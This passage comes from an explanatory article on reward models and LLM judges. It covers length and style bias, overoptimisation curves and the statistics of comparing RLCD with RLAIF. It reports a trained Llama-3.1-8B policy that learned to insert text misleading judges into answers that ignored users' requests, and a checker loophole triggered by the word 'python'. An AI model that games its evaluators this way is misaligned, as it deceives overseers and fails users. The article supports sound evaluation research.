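Some of the bias came from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic features while keeping the meaning, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting habits lowered it to 9.8%. Part of both reductions may come from the rewriting itself, because passing every answer through the same model makes the students sound more alike.

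Preference leakage probably doesn't explain RLCD's lead over context distillation. With 7B data, LLaMA-7B generated the training answers and was also the base of the held-out reward model. Only context distillation trained the policy to copy those answers directly, so leakage would have raised its scores the most. But it scored below RLCD in every setting.

### A policy that misled judges from two developers

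Experiments by Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale show how much a policy can gain by exploiting shared errors. Besides the simple judges, which led to overoptimisation, they trained *reasoning judges*, which write out their reasoning before scoring. They started with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, trained them to imitate the reasoning and scores of the reference judge, and then improved them through reinforcement learning. The reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is the stronger judge used for evaluation.

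Policies trained with these reasoning judges got close to the top score from their own judges and very high scores from the reference judge. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. Judging by these scores alone, the reasoning judges appeared to have solved overoptimisation.

The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of the most successful policies, a trained Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to mislead the judge and did so consistently. Its answers didn't do what the user had asked, but they contained text that led the judge to rate them highly. The reference judge still failed to detect this behaviour after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target it.

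The same policy also scored 89.6% on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that had no part in its training. GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored higher than much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). The benchmark failed to expose the policy even though it used different prompts and a different judge, and compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

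An evaluator from another model family therefore doesn't guarantee different errors. The training judge was an Alibaba model and GPT-4.1 is an OpenAI model, but the judge had learned its reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, which is also from OpenAI. That connection may explain part of the overlap, and part may come from a weakness that many LLM judges have, since they all have to read the text they are judging. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

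The effect was also uneven. This policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard-prompt section, and policies that started from two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

Liu and colleagues' comparisons between training judges provide further evidence that shared errors were responsible. The agreement figures below measure how closely each training judge matched the reference judge on ordinary answers. Each figure is a chance-corrected statistic multiplied by 100.

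| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | low |
| Simple, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | low |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, also imitated the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | very high |

The two reasoning judges differed by less than one point in their agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers, but only the one trained to imitate the reference judge's reasoning produced policies that the reference judge rated highly. That judge probably inherited weaknesses that ordinary answers rarely reveal, so a policy trained against it could learn to exploit the same weaknesses in the reference judge.

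### Length in the RLCD comparison

The most common shared error is probably a preference for longer answers and for certain styles, such as heavy formatting or a confident tone. People often choose longer answers, so reward models trained on their labels learn to give longer answers higher scores. Many LLM judges have a similar tendency.

Yang and colleagues measured the average length of each policy's answers in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. They set a limit of 300 tokens.

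| Policy | Harmlessness, 7B data | Helpfulness, 7B data | Harmlessness, 30B data | Helpfulness, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LLaMA | 67.5 | 79.1 | 67.5 | 79.1 |
| RLAIF | 42.1 | about 34 | 78.1 | 84.7 |
| Context distillation | 26.5 | 34.1 | 30.5 | 37.7 |
| RLCD | 66.5 | 118.0 | 73.3 | 108.3 |

RLCD had its clearest win on helpfulness with 7B data, where its answers were more than three times as long as those of the other two methods. With 30B data, RLAIF's answers became much longer and RLCD's lead over it disappeared. Context distillation's answers stayed short, and it remained more than a point behind RLCD. The differences in reward between the trained policies are roughly what we'd expect from an evaluator that gives longer answers higher scores.

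But length alone doesn't explain the ranking. With 30B data, RLCD's helpfulness answers averaged 24 tokens longer than RLAIF's but scored 0.11 lower. Plain LLaMA wrote longer helpfulness answers than context distillation in both settings but scored much lower. RLCD's harmlessness answers with 30B data were slightly shorter than RLAIF's but scored 0.30 higher.

GPT-4's judgments don't simply follow length. With training data from the 30B model, RLCD's story outlines averaged 139 tokens and RLAIF's averaged 89, but GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines 64.1% of the time.

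Length may have contributed to the disagreement over harmlessness with 7B data. RLAIF's answers averaged 42 tokens, and context distillation's averaged 27. The held-out model scored the longer answers higher, while people and GPT-4 seemed to prefer the shorter ones.

### How much of the reward comes from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied the effect of length directly, and one of their three datasets was RLCD's helpfulness data. They trained a reward model on about 40,000 preference pairs from this dataset and used it to train a LLaMA-7B policy that could already follow instructions. Training increased the policy's average answer length from 59 to 94 tokens and its reward by 0.94.

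To see how much of this gain was due to length, they grouped the answers from before and after training into 20-token length ranges. They compared the average rewards within each group and averaged the differences, giving larger groups more weight. If training had only made answers longer, rewards within each group would have stayed the same. They rose by about 0.25, so about 27% of the gain remained after accounting for length. The figure was 2% for a dataset of long answers to general questions and 53% for technical questions.

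The 27% is a rough estimate because answers in the same length group can be for different prompts, so the arbitrary constant that a reward model can add for each prompt no longer cancels. For example, the answer to a prompt may grow from 50 tokens before training to 100 afterwards, which puts the two answers in different groups.

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula based only on answer length. For the RLCD data, the reward was highest at 120 tokens and fell as answers got shorter or longer. A group of LLM judges preferred the policy trained with this formula to the starting model on 64% of prompts, compared with 63% for the policy trained with the real reward model.

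Two other results suggest that the judges were not just choosing longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues took eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the average length was 117 tokens and the win rate was only 52%. When they trained on length without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, answers grew to 163 tokens and won 51% of comparisons. They suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition and other padding, so the policy had to find more descriptive ways of writing longer answers.

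Balancing the training data by length did not remove the preference for longer answers. The correlation between length and reward was 0.67 for the ordinary RLCD reward model. Selecting pairs so that the preferred answer was no more likely to be the longer one reduced the correlation only to 0.62 and lowered accuracy from 80% to 73%.

These measurements describe the reward used in training, not Yang and colleagues' held-out model. They show that training on RLCD's pairs teaches a policy to write longer answers. If the held-out model also rewards length for its own sake, part of RLCD's held-out gain on helpfulness comes from an error that the held-out model shares with the training reward.

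### Style bias in newer reward models

Newer reward models still have this problem. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on human votes from a chatbot arena, using pairs in which style pointed towards one answer and people had chosen the other. The models agreed with people on 20%, 23%, 34%, 36% and 51% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so four of the five usually chose the answer that style pointed towards.

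The test contains only pairs where style is misleading, so these models would agree with people more often on a normal sample. The results are still relevant to choosing a held-out evaluator, because most of the five models made errors in the same direction even though they are built on different base models (Qwen, Mistral, Llama and InternLM). If a researcher trained with one of the four weaker models and evaluated with another, the evaluator would probably reward the same stylistic habits as the training signal.

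The researchers reduced the bias by editing the final layer of each reward model so that its score depended less on features such as length and confidence. On pairs where style and human preference conflict, average agreement with the human preference rose from about 33% to 51%. That is a large improvement, but it only brings the models to the level of guessing.

### Comparing answers at equal length

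A *length-controlled* comparison estimates which method would do better if both wrote equally long answers. Sorting answers by length, as Singhal and colleagues did, is one way to do this. It works poorly when the lengths barely overlap, which happened with two of their datasets.

Another way is to fit a logistic regression to the evaluator's choices on individual prompts:

log odds that the evaluator prefers A = a + b × (length of A − length of B)

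Here a is the log odds that the evaluator prefers A when both answers are the same length, and b is the change in log odds for each extra token in A's answer. Suppose a is 0.1, b is 0.01 and A's answers are 40 tokens longer. The log odds are then 0.5, a 62% chance that the evaluator prefers A. At equal length the log odds are 0.1 and the chance is 52.5%, so most of A's advantage is associated with length. This method avoids the problem with prompt constants because each comparison uses two answers to the same prompt.

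Researchers could apply this method to the RLCD comparison by using the difference in scores in place of the log odds. They would need the length and held-out score of every answer, not just Yang and colleagues' averages.

The main objection to length control is that longer answers are sometimes better. Yang and colleagues argue that longer outputs may serve users better on helpfulness and story outlines, and that RLCD learned this more fully. On the Edison question, for instance, RLCD's policy used more words than context distillation's partly because it named more inventions. Adjusting for length removes some of the credit for that extra information as well as for padding.

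Singhal and colleagues also accept that making answers longer can be a legitimate improvement. When they added a length penalty to training on the RLCD data, the policy's answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, and LLM judges preferred answers from the policy trained without the penalty 56% of the time. The shorter answers may have left out something useful, or the judges may also have been biased toward longer answers.

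The unadjusted result concerns the answers that users would actually get, while the length-adjusted result is meant to show whether a method has done more than change their length. If method A wins before the adjustment and ties afterwards, its advantage may still be real, so a sensible next step is to ask people whether the extra text is useful.

Adjusting for length and style leaves other shared errors in place. In the Meta and Yale experiments, Liu and colleagues trained another policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. This policy also learned to mislead judges. Even with Arena-Hard's own style adjustment, it scored 90.8% on the benchmark's creative writing section and 86.2% on its hard prompts.

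## How training pressure changes what the evaluator sees

Researchers usually check a reward model or judge on answers that existed before training began. They then use it to score answers from a policy that has been trained for many steps to produce whatever its training signal rewards. The evaluator stays the same, but it can become less accurate because the answers have changed.

Suppose an evaluator picks the better of two answers 90% of the time when neither cites an invented source, but only 40% of the time when one does. If 2% of ordinary pairs contain an invented source, overall accuracy is 89% and nobody is likely to notice the weakness. If training leads the policy to invent sources in 60% of pairs, accuracy falls to 60%.

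Both the training signal and the held-out evaluator can become less accurate during training. Training doesn't directly reward answers for exploiting the held-out evaluator's mistakes, but those mistakes can still become more common, either because the training signal shares them or because the new answers are unlike any the evaluator learned from. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect training signals, describes a model that checked whether answers were correct. It rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

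RLCD's harmlessness policy with 7B data often refused in similar words. Yang and colleagues took up to 20 words from each answer and measured the share of three-word sequences that were distinct. It was 94.7% for plain LLaMA, 96.7% for RLAIF and 91.7% for context distillation, but only 66.4% for RLCD. Many of RLCD's refusals were correct, so the repetition isn't necessarily a fault, but it means that an evaluator's error about one stock phrase affects many answers. If half of the answers contain a phrase that the held-out model overrates by 0.4, the average score is 0.2 too high, which is more than half of RLCD's 0.32 lead over RLAIF in this setting.

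### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimisation directly requires people to label answers at every stage of training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model, which had six billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to score the answers in 100,000 pairs and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair "better". They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

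They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n* sampling, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is kept. This doesn't train the policy, but a larger n increases the optimisation pressure on the proxy, much as more reinforcement learning does.

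Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero at the start and grows as the policy drifts. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score well:

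best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Scores have no natural zero, so the researchers set the starting policy's average to 0. The constant α describes the early gain, β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it, and both depend on the proxy. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
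|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising after the peak, so it doesn't show that the gold score has started to fall.

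Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined later, and more training data generally helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 training pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

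In these experiments, penalizing drift from the starting policy did not raise the gold score at a given distance from it, and worked much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Different training methods can apply different amounts of pressure at the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning increased KL divergence much more than best-of-n did for the same gain, and some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy score or the held-out score. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores.

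### Why the gold score falls

The simple model of shared errors in the previous section cannot produce such a fall, because half of any increase in its training signal is real improvement. Gao and colleagues derive the general version, in which the real share is the variance of true value divided by the combined variance of true value and noise. If such noise were the only problem, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

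They attribute most of the fall to a change in the answers. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even ones far longer than any it was trained on. At some point, extra length stops improving the answers and begins to make them worse.

Fresh labels can reduce this problem. Suppose developers retrain the proxy k times during reinforcement learning, so that each version only has to guide the policy over a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold score is

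k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

which is βd log k higher than with a single proxy. Gao and colleagues derived this from their fitted curve but did not test it. It doesn't remove the loss from ordinary noise, which they associate with α.

### What a gold score can establish

In this design, the gold score is correct by definition, because the gold model produced the labels used to train the proxies. Any gap between the proxy and gold scores is therefore the proxy's error. This lets researchers measure overoptimisation precisely, but it leaves out errors in the gold model.

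Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't capture the difference between labels and what people want. They also warn that the results may not carry over to human labels, because reward models have a lot in common with one another. They thought their models were too weak to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and expected that such manipulation could cause the fitted curves to stop holding. A policy misled judges in Liu and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that this risk is no longer hypothetical.

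Other researchers have reused the design. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization (2023)* explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies, to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

The held-out model in the RLCD comparison resembles a gold model, but it did not label the training data for RLAIF or RLCD, so when its scores differ from those of one of their reward models, that reward model isn't necessarily wrong. Gao and colleagues' curves are a good reason to expect that too much training can make a policy worse, but they can't show where the RLCD study's policies were on such a curve.

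### The puzzle of RLAIF's harmlessness score

With 7B data, RLAIF's harmlessness reward model agreed with people on only 35.6% of pairs. Yet the policy trained against it scored 1.11 on the held-out model, compared with 0.26 for plain LLaMA. That gap of 0.85 implies that about 70% of labellers would prefer the RLAIF policy's answer. This is strange because the held-out model was trained on human labels, and RLAIF's reward model usually disagreed with human labels.

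Besides this accuracy, Yang and colleagues report the average probability that each reward model assigned to the human-preferred answer being the better one.

| Reward model | Harmlessness accuracy | Harmlessness probability | Helpfulness accuracy | Helpfulness probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B data | 35.6% | 0.492 | 60.6% | 0.508 |
| RLCD, 7B data | 52.4% | 0.516 | 64.4% | 0.601 |
| RLAIF, 30B data | 45.7% | 0.489 | 66.2% | 0.551 |
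| RLCD, 30B data | 55.9% | 0.542 | 66.7% | 0.628 |

As another possible reason for RLAIF's low harmlessness accuracy, Yang and colleagues note that *Constitutional AI* needed both a much larger model and worked examples to do better than chance. The small models in *Constitutional AI* scored close to chance, while RLAIF scored clearly below it, but the *Constitutional AI* test was easier because it used only answers that people had rated as extremely harmful or harmless. Adding the same examples to RLAIF's labelling prompt raised accuracy with 7B data to only 40.6%.

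These reasons explain the accuracy but not the held-out gain. Yang and colleagues thought the 7B policy's poor answers might be due to its reward model's low accuracy, and people and GPT-4 rated the policy about the same as plain LLaMA. The simplest explanation in this setting is that the held-out score is wrong.

That explanation doesn't fit the 30B data. RLAIF's reward model was still below chance at 45.7%, but its policy scored well above plain LLaMA on the held-out reward model and in the rankings inferred from human and GPT-4 judgments. So a reward model can do worse than guessing on a fixed set of pairs and still train a policy that several evaluators rate above the base model.

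One possible reason is that the answers within a test pair don't differ in the same ways as the policy's answers do. The test answers came from Anthropic's models, which were already assistants, whereas plain LLaMA often rambles or continues the conversation by itself. For example, the training reward might equal twice an answer's tidiness minus its harmlessness, and the held-out score might equal tidiness plus harmlessness. If both answers in every test pair are equally tidy, the training reward always scores the less harmless one higher, so its accuracy is 0%. But if training raises tidiness from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowers harmlessness from 0.5 to 0.4, the training reward rises from −0.1 to 1.4 and the held-out score rises from 0.7 to 1.3.

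There is a little evidence for this. The lengths of plain LLaMA's harmlessness answers had a standard deviation of 89.1 tokens, compared with 40.9 for RLAIF's policy with 7B data, so some of plain LLaMA's answers were very long. RLAIF's policy may have learned to stop rambling, and the held-out model may have given it higher scores for that. But Yang and colleagues did not test whether this caused the gain.

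Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly a reward model prefers one answer. RLAIF's average probability of 0.492 is very close to 0.5, so many of its wrong choices were probably narrow. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards the answers with the highest scores, and the reward model may have been more reliable on those than on typical pairs. The shared LLaMA-7B base and the crowdworkers' labelling question could also have contributed to the held-out gain.

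### Choosing when to stop

A final score also depends on how long each policy was trained and how strongly drift was penalised. Yang and colleagues chose these settings for RLAIF and RLCD using each method's own reward model. The longest runs had 80 steps of 512 answers each, or about 41,000 answers. The researchers had noticed that too many steps made performance somewhat worse. On story outlines, both methods deteriorated earlier, for example by producing repetitive text, so the researchers fixed training at 20 steps for that task.

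A method's own reward may keep rising after real quality has peaked, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Selecting a policy by that reward can therefore favor one that has trained for too long. It can also disadvantage a method with a poor reward model twice, since the same model supplies the training rewards and is used to choose the settings.

The held-out comparison therefore tests each method combined with its own way of choosing settings. RLAIF might do better or worse against RLCD if training for both had stopped at other points. Yang and colleagues did not publish held-out scores for the other combinations, so we can't tell how much the choice of settings mattered.

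### Better judges that trained worse policies

Raychev and colleagues tested whether training with a more accurate judge produces a better policy. Their task was creative writing, and all their models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The evaluator agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used it to label more story pairs, and trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those pairs.

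Some of these judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often at every size. The researchers then used each judge to train a policy. The policy repeatedly wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge chose between them, and training made the chosen story more likely.

The table shows how many Elo points higher the gold evaluator rated the answer-only judge's policy than the reasoning judge's policy. Each figure compares the two policies at their best points in training.

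| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judges won in seven of eight settings. Their average lead across all eight was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five settings the interval is entirely above zero, but it covers only uncertainty about the recorded comparisons. Retraining each policy could change the results further.

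Raychev and colleagues also saved one reasoning judge at several points in its own training. Its agreement with the gold evaluator rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The 250-step version trained a better policy than the more accurate 300-step version.

The answer-only judges were trained to copy the correct verdict, while the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning. Because their training also differed, these experiments don't show that reasoning itself was the problem.

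The choice of evaluator may also matter, because the gold evaluator is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share more errors with the answer-only judges. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, the answer-only policy began 94% of its stories with the same line at its highest-rated point, but the gold evaluator still rated it above its competitor.

As a check, the researchers used a different and much larger Qwen3 model to compare the best policies from two of the settings. The answer-only policy won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. It won 17 of 40 with the 4B judge and 25 of 40 with the 14B judge.

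Raychev and colleagues call this follow-up inconclusive, and it is too small to show which policies are better, but it is informative about the size of the lead. The Elo leads in these two settings were 135 and 269 points, which correspond to win rates of about 68% and 82%. If the second judge had the same preferences as the gold evaluator, we would expect about 60 wins in 80 comparisons. The second judge did not find the same large advantage. Uncertainty in the Elo leads and the second judge's different instructions could each explain part of the difference.

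The follow-up casts little doubt on the study's finding that judges that agreed more with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories often trained policies that the same evaluator rated lower. This is a problem for anyone choosing a training judge by its accuracy on a fixed set, whether or not the gold evaluator's ratings reflect writing quality. The claim that answer-only judges produce better writing needs support from an evaluator we have independent reason to trust, which the follow-up doesn't provide.

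### Reading a curve instead of an endpoint

When methods are compared on one final score each, the winner can depend on exactly when training stopped. Raychev and colleagues compared a reasoning judge with an untrained version of the same model, using 4B policies. At step 450, the trained judge's policy led 577 to 414 in Elo. At step 460, the untrained judge's policy led 542 to 501.

The whole curve also shows a decline that neither endpoint would reveal. The trained judge's policy reached 803 points at step 320 and then fell to 501, while its rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The two ratings are on separate scales, but their opposite directions are meaningful.

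In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to study training with rubrics. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on questions from other datasets. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each answer. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much, so they used it only for testing.

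For the 8B-parameter medical policy, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

The researchers treat the divergence as evidence of overoptimisation but do not interpret the size of the gap. The gap was 29 points at its smallest, which could just mean that the training judge is more lenient. A constant bias would keep the gap at 29 points however good or bad the answers are, so it can't make one score rise while the other falls.

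But a judge's bias may change as the answers change. If the stronger judge unfairly marks down long answers and training makes answers longer, the scores it gives could fall while quality stays the same. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and looked for other evidence. The training judge's extra credit went mostly to criteria that the stronger judge rejected, and answers from late in training were full of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every late answer from the ordinary policy hit the length limit. This evidence makes a real decline in quality more likely, although the stronger judge's verdicts are still not ground truth.

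They propose to fix this by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. A policy that learns a trick for satisfying one criterion is then rewarded for it only some of the time. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the eight-billion-parameter policies.

| Criteria left out | Medical, best point | Medical, average for steps 400–600 | Science, best point | Science, average for steps 400–600 |
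|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The three medical policies have nearly the same peak scores. Leaving out half the criteria helps mainly by slowing the later decline, and in science it adds about 7 points on average between steps 400 and 600. The training reward would not have shown this, because it stayed between 94.8% and 98.0% for all six policies. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between the two dropout rates mean little.

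Which column matters depends on how developers decide when to stop training. If they can run the stronger judge every 20 steps, they can keep the best policy and avoid much of the decline without changing the rubrics. But the judge's score for that policy is then no longer fully held out, because they used the judge to choose it. If they must pick a stopping point in advance, resistance to later decline matters more.

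### Evidence that a cheap judge can be enough

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion about imperfect training judges. They trained Qwen3 policies on rubrics for medical, legal and financial questions, using 12 judges selected from the 52 they screened. The 12 ranged from small open models to expensive commercial ones, and some runs failed to finish. Three strong models from different developers, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the finished policies. None of the three had supplied training rewards.

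An inexpensive open model, Gemma 4 26B, worked almost as well as the best judge available. Policies trained with it scored 1.0 percentage point below the best policy in each comparison, averaged over the three subjects, two sets of test questions and three evaluators. They achieved 95% of the possible improvement over the untrained model, and grading cost 98.8% less than with the evaluators' grading procedure. A still cheaper selection rule saved 99.7%, and its policies scored 2.7 points below the best on average, but they achieved only 46% of the possible improvement on the full set of medical questions.

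The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well each training judge agreed with the evaluators on a fixed set of answers. A judge's F1 is high only if it credits most of the criteria that the evaluator credits and few others. On the full medical set, GPT-OSS-20B had a higher F1 than Grok 4.20, but the eight-billion-parameter policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.37, while the one trained with Grok scored 0.46. The policy trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 0.45.

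Very weak judges could still do harm. LFM2 24B had an F1 of only 0.54 on the hard medical questions, and the smallest policy trained with it scored well below its untrained version. Training with Qwen3 8B also produced a policy that scored below the untrained model, even though the judge's F1 was about 0.76, the same as Gemma 4 26B's. Plesner and colleagues therefore agree with Raychev and colleagues that accuracy on fixed answers is an unreliable way to rank training judges, and differ from the rubric dropout study mainly on how well a policy can do with an imperfect judge.

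Training length may explain part of that difference. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 101 steps, while the medical decline in the rubric dropout study began after about 240. But step counts are a poor measure of pressure here, because Plesner and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high. Their medical runs also went through the training questions more than three times, compared with about 1.3 times in the first 600 steps of the dropout study.

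The studies also used different judges. The rubric dropout study used only GPT-4o-mini, which Mahmoud and colleagues found much easier to exploit than a stronger judge. Plesner and colleagues' best results came from better judges, such as the Gemma 4 models. They chose the "balanced" option, Gemma 4 26B, after seeing how all the policies had scored, so its average shortfall of 1.0 point may be larger in a new setting. They also did not specifically test whether policies were exploiting the judges. Their main comparisons use one score from each finished run, and a policy that had peaked and begun to decline could still score well above its untrained version.

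The kind of error may matter more than its frequency. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey, which mostly covers mathematics and programming, that random errors usually only slow learning. In one experiment, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more dangerous than scattered ones. In a set of arithmetic tasks, training with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced the model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another checker accepted a trigger only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A judge that makes many scattered mistakes may therefore train a better policy than a more accurate judge with one reliable loophole. An F1 score from ordinary answers does not reveal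 which judge has the loophole.

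## Why a method wins on most prompts or settings but not all

RLCD had the highest held-out score in three of Yang and colleagues' four settings. Each score is an average over many prompts, so the method with the highest score can still lose on individual prompts or do badly on one kind of prompt. It can also lose its lead when a larger model labels the data. Losses on individual prompts are the least surprising, because they happen even to a method that is much better on average.

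### The spread behind an average gap

For each prompt, take RLCD's held-out score minus RLAIF's. These gaps have a mean, m, and a standard deviation, s, which measures how much they vary between prompts. If they follow a normal curve, the share of prompts on which RLCD scores higher is

win rate = Φ(m/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Yang and colleagues' averages give m, but they don't report s. The table shows the win rates for three assumed values.

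| Setting | Mean gap (m) | Win rate if s = 0.5 | Win rate if s = 1.5 | Win rate if s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B data | 0.32 | 74% | 58% | 55% |
| Helpfulness, 7B data | 0.92 | 97% | 73% | 64% |
| Harmlessness, 30B data | 0.30 | 73% | 58% | 55% |
| Helpfulness, 30B data | −0.11 | 41% | 47% | 48% |

If s is 1.5, RLAIF still scores higher than RLCD on 27% of prompts in the comparison where RLCD's lead is largest. Ordinary variation between answers is enough to explain those prompts, so they don't by themselves show a weakness in RLCD.

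We could estimate s from GPT-4's verdicts if GPT-4 judged answers the same way as the held-out model. On harmlessness, GPT-4 chose RLCD over RLAIF 84.8% of the time with 7B data and 60.3% with 30B data, although the mean gaps are almost equal. Under the normal curve, these rates imply that s is 0.31 with 7B data and 1.15 with 30B data. This change is suspiciously large, so GPT-4 and the held-out model probably disagree about RLAIF's answers with 7B data, as their rankings of the policies also suggest.

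### When the average and the win rate disagree

Under a normal curve, a positive average gap always comes with a win rate above 50%. The two can point in opposite directions only if the gaps are lopsided. Suppose method A wins by 0.2 on 70 prompts and loses by 1.0 on the other 30. Its average gap is

(70 × 0.2 − 30 × 1.0) / 100 = −0.16

so A wins 70% of the prompts and has the lower average score. This could happen if A usually writes slightly better answers but sometimes fails badly. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that one very bad answer can spoil an otherwise strong model's average reward but has only a limited effect on its win rate.

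The average is the better summary when the size of a failure matters and the evaluator's large gaps are believable. For example, one dangerous reply to a harmlessness prompt may matter more than many slightly curt ones. Even then, the reply with the largest gap isn't necessarily the most dangerous.

The win rate is the better summary if the question is which method's answer scores higher more often. It ignores the size of the gap, so stretching the evaluator's scale doesn't change it. It is also safer when large gaps may be unreliable, for example because one policy writes answers unlike any in the evaluator's training data.

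A third figure, the predicted share of labellers who would prefer A, is 47% in this example. Researchers with the individual scores can report all of these figures, along with the share of prompts on which a method loses by more than, say, 1 point. They should choose the main figure before seeing the results, or they may pick whichever favours their method.

### Error bars for paired scores

A study tests only a sample of possible prompts, and another sample would give a somewhat different average gap. If the prompts are independent, the variance of an average over n gaps is s²/n, so its standard error is

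standard error = s / √n

This is a *paired* standard error because each gap compares two answers to the same prompt. The spread of the gaps depends on the spread of each method's scores and on the correlation, ρ, between them:

s² = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B

Suppose both methods' scores have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.7, because some prompts lead to high scores for both methods. Then s² is 2.4 and s is about 1.55. If the researchers had tested the methods on different prompts, the last term would disappear, s² would be 8, and they would need more than three times as many prompts for the same precision. Separate error bars around each method's average have the same drawback, because they include variation between prompts that cancels in the comparison.

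The paired standard error matters most for RLCD's one loss, the gap of −0.11 on helpfulness with 30B data. If the held-out scores cover 1,000 prompts and s is 1.5, the standard error is 0.047 and the gap is 2.3 standard errors from zero. If s is 2.5, the standard error is 0.079 and the gap is 1.4 standard errors from zero. The usual threshold is 1.96, so the loss is statistically significant only if s is below about 1.8, and readers can't check this unless the spread s is reported. RLCD's three leads over RLAIF are safer, since even the smallest is 3.8 standard errors from zero with s at 2.5.

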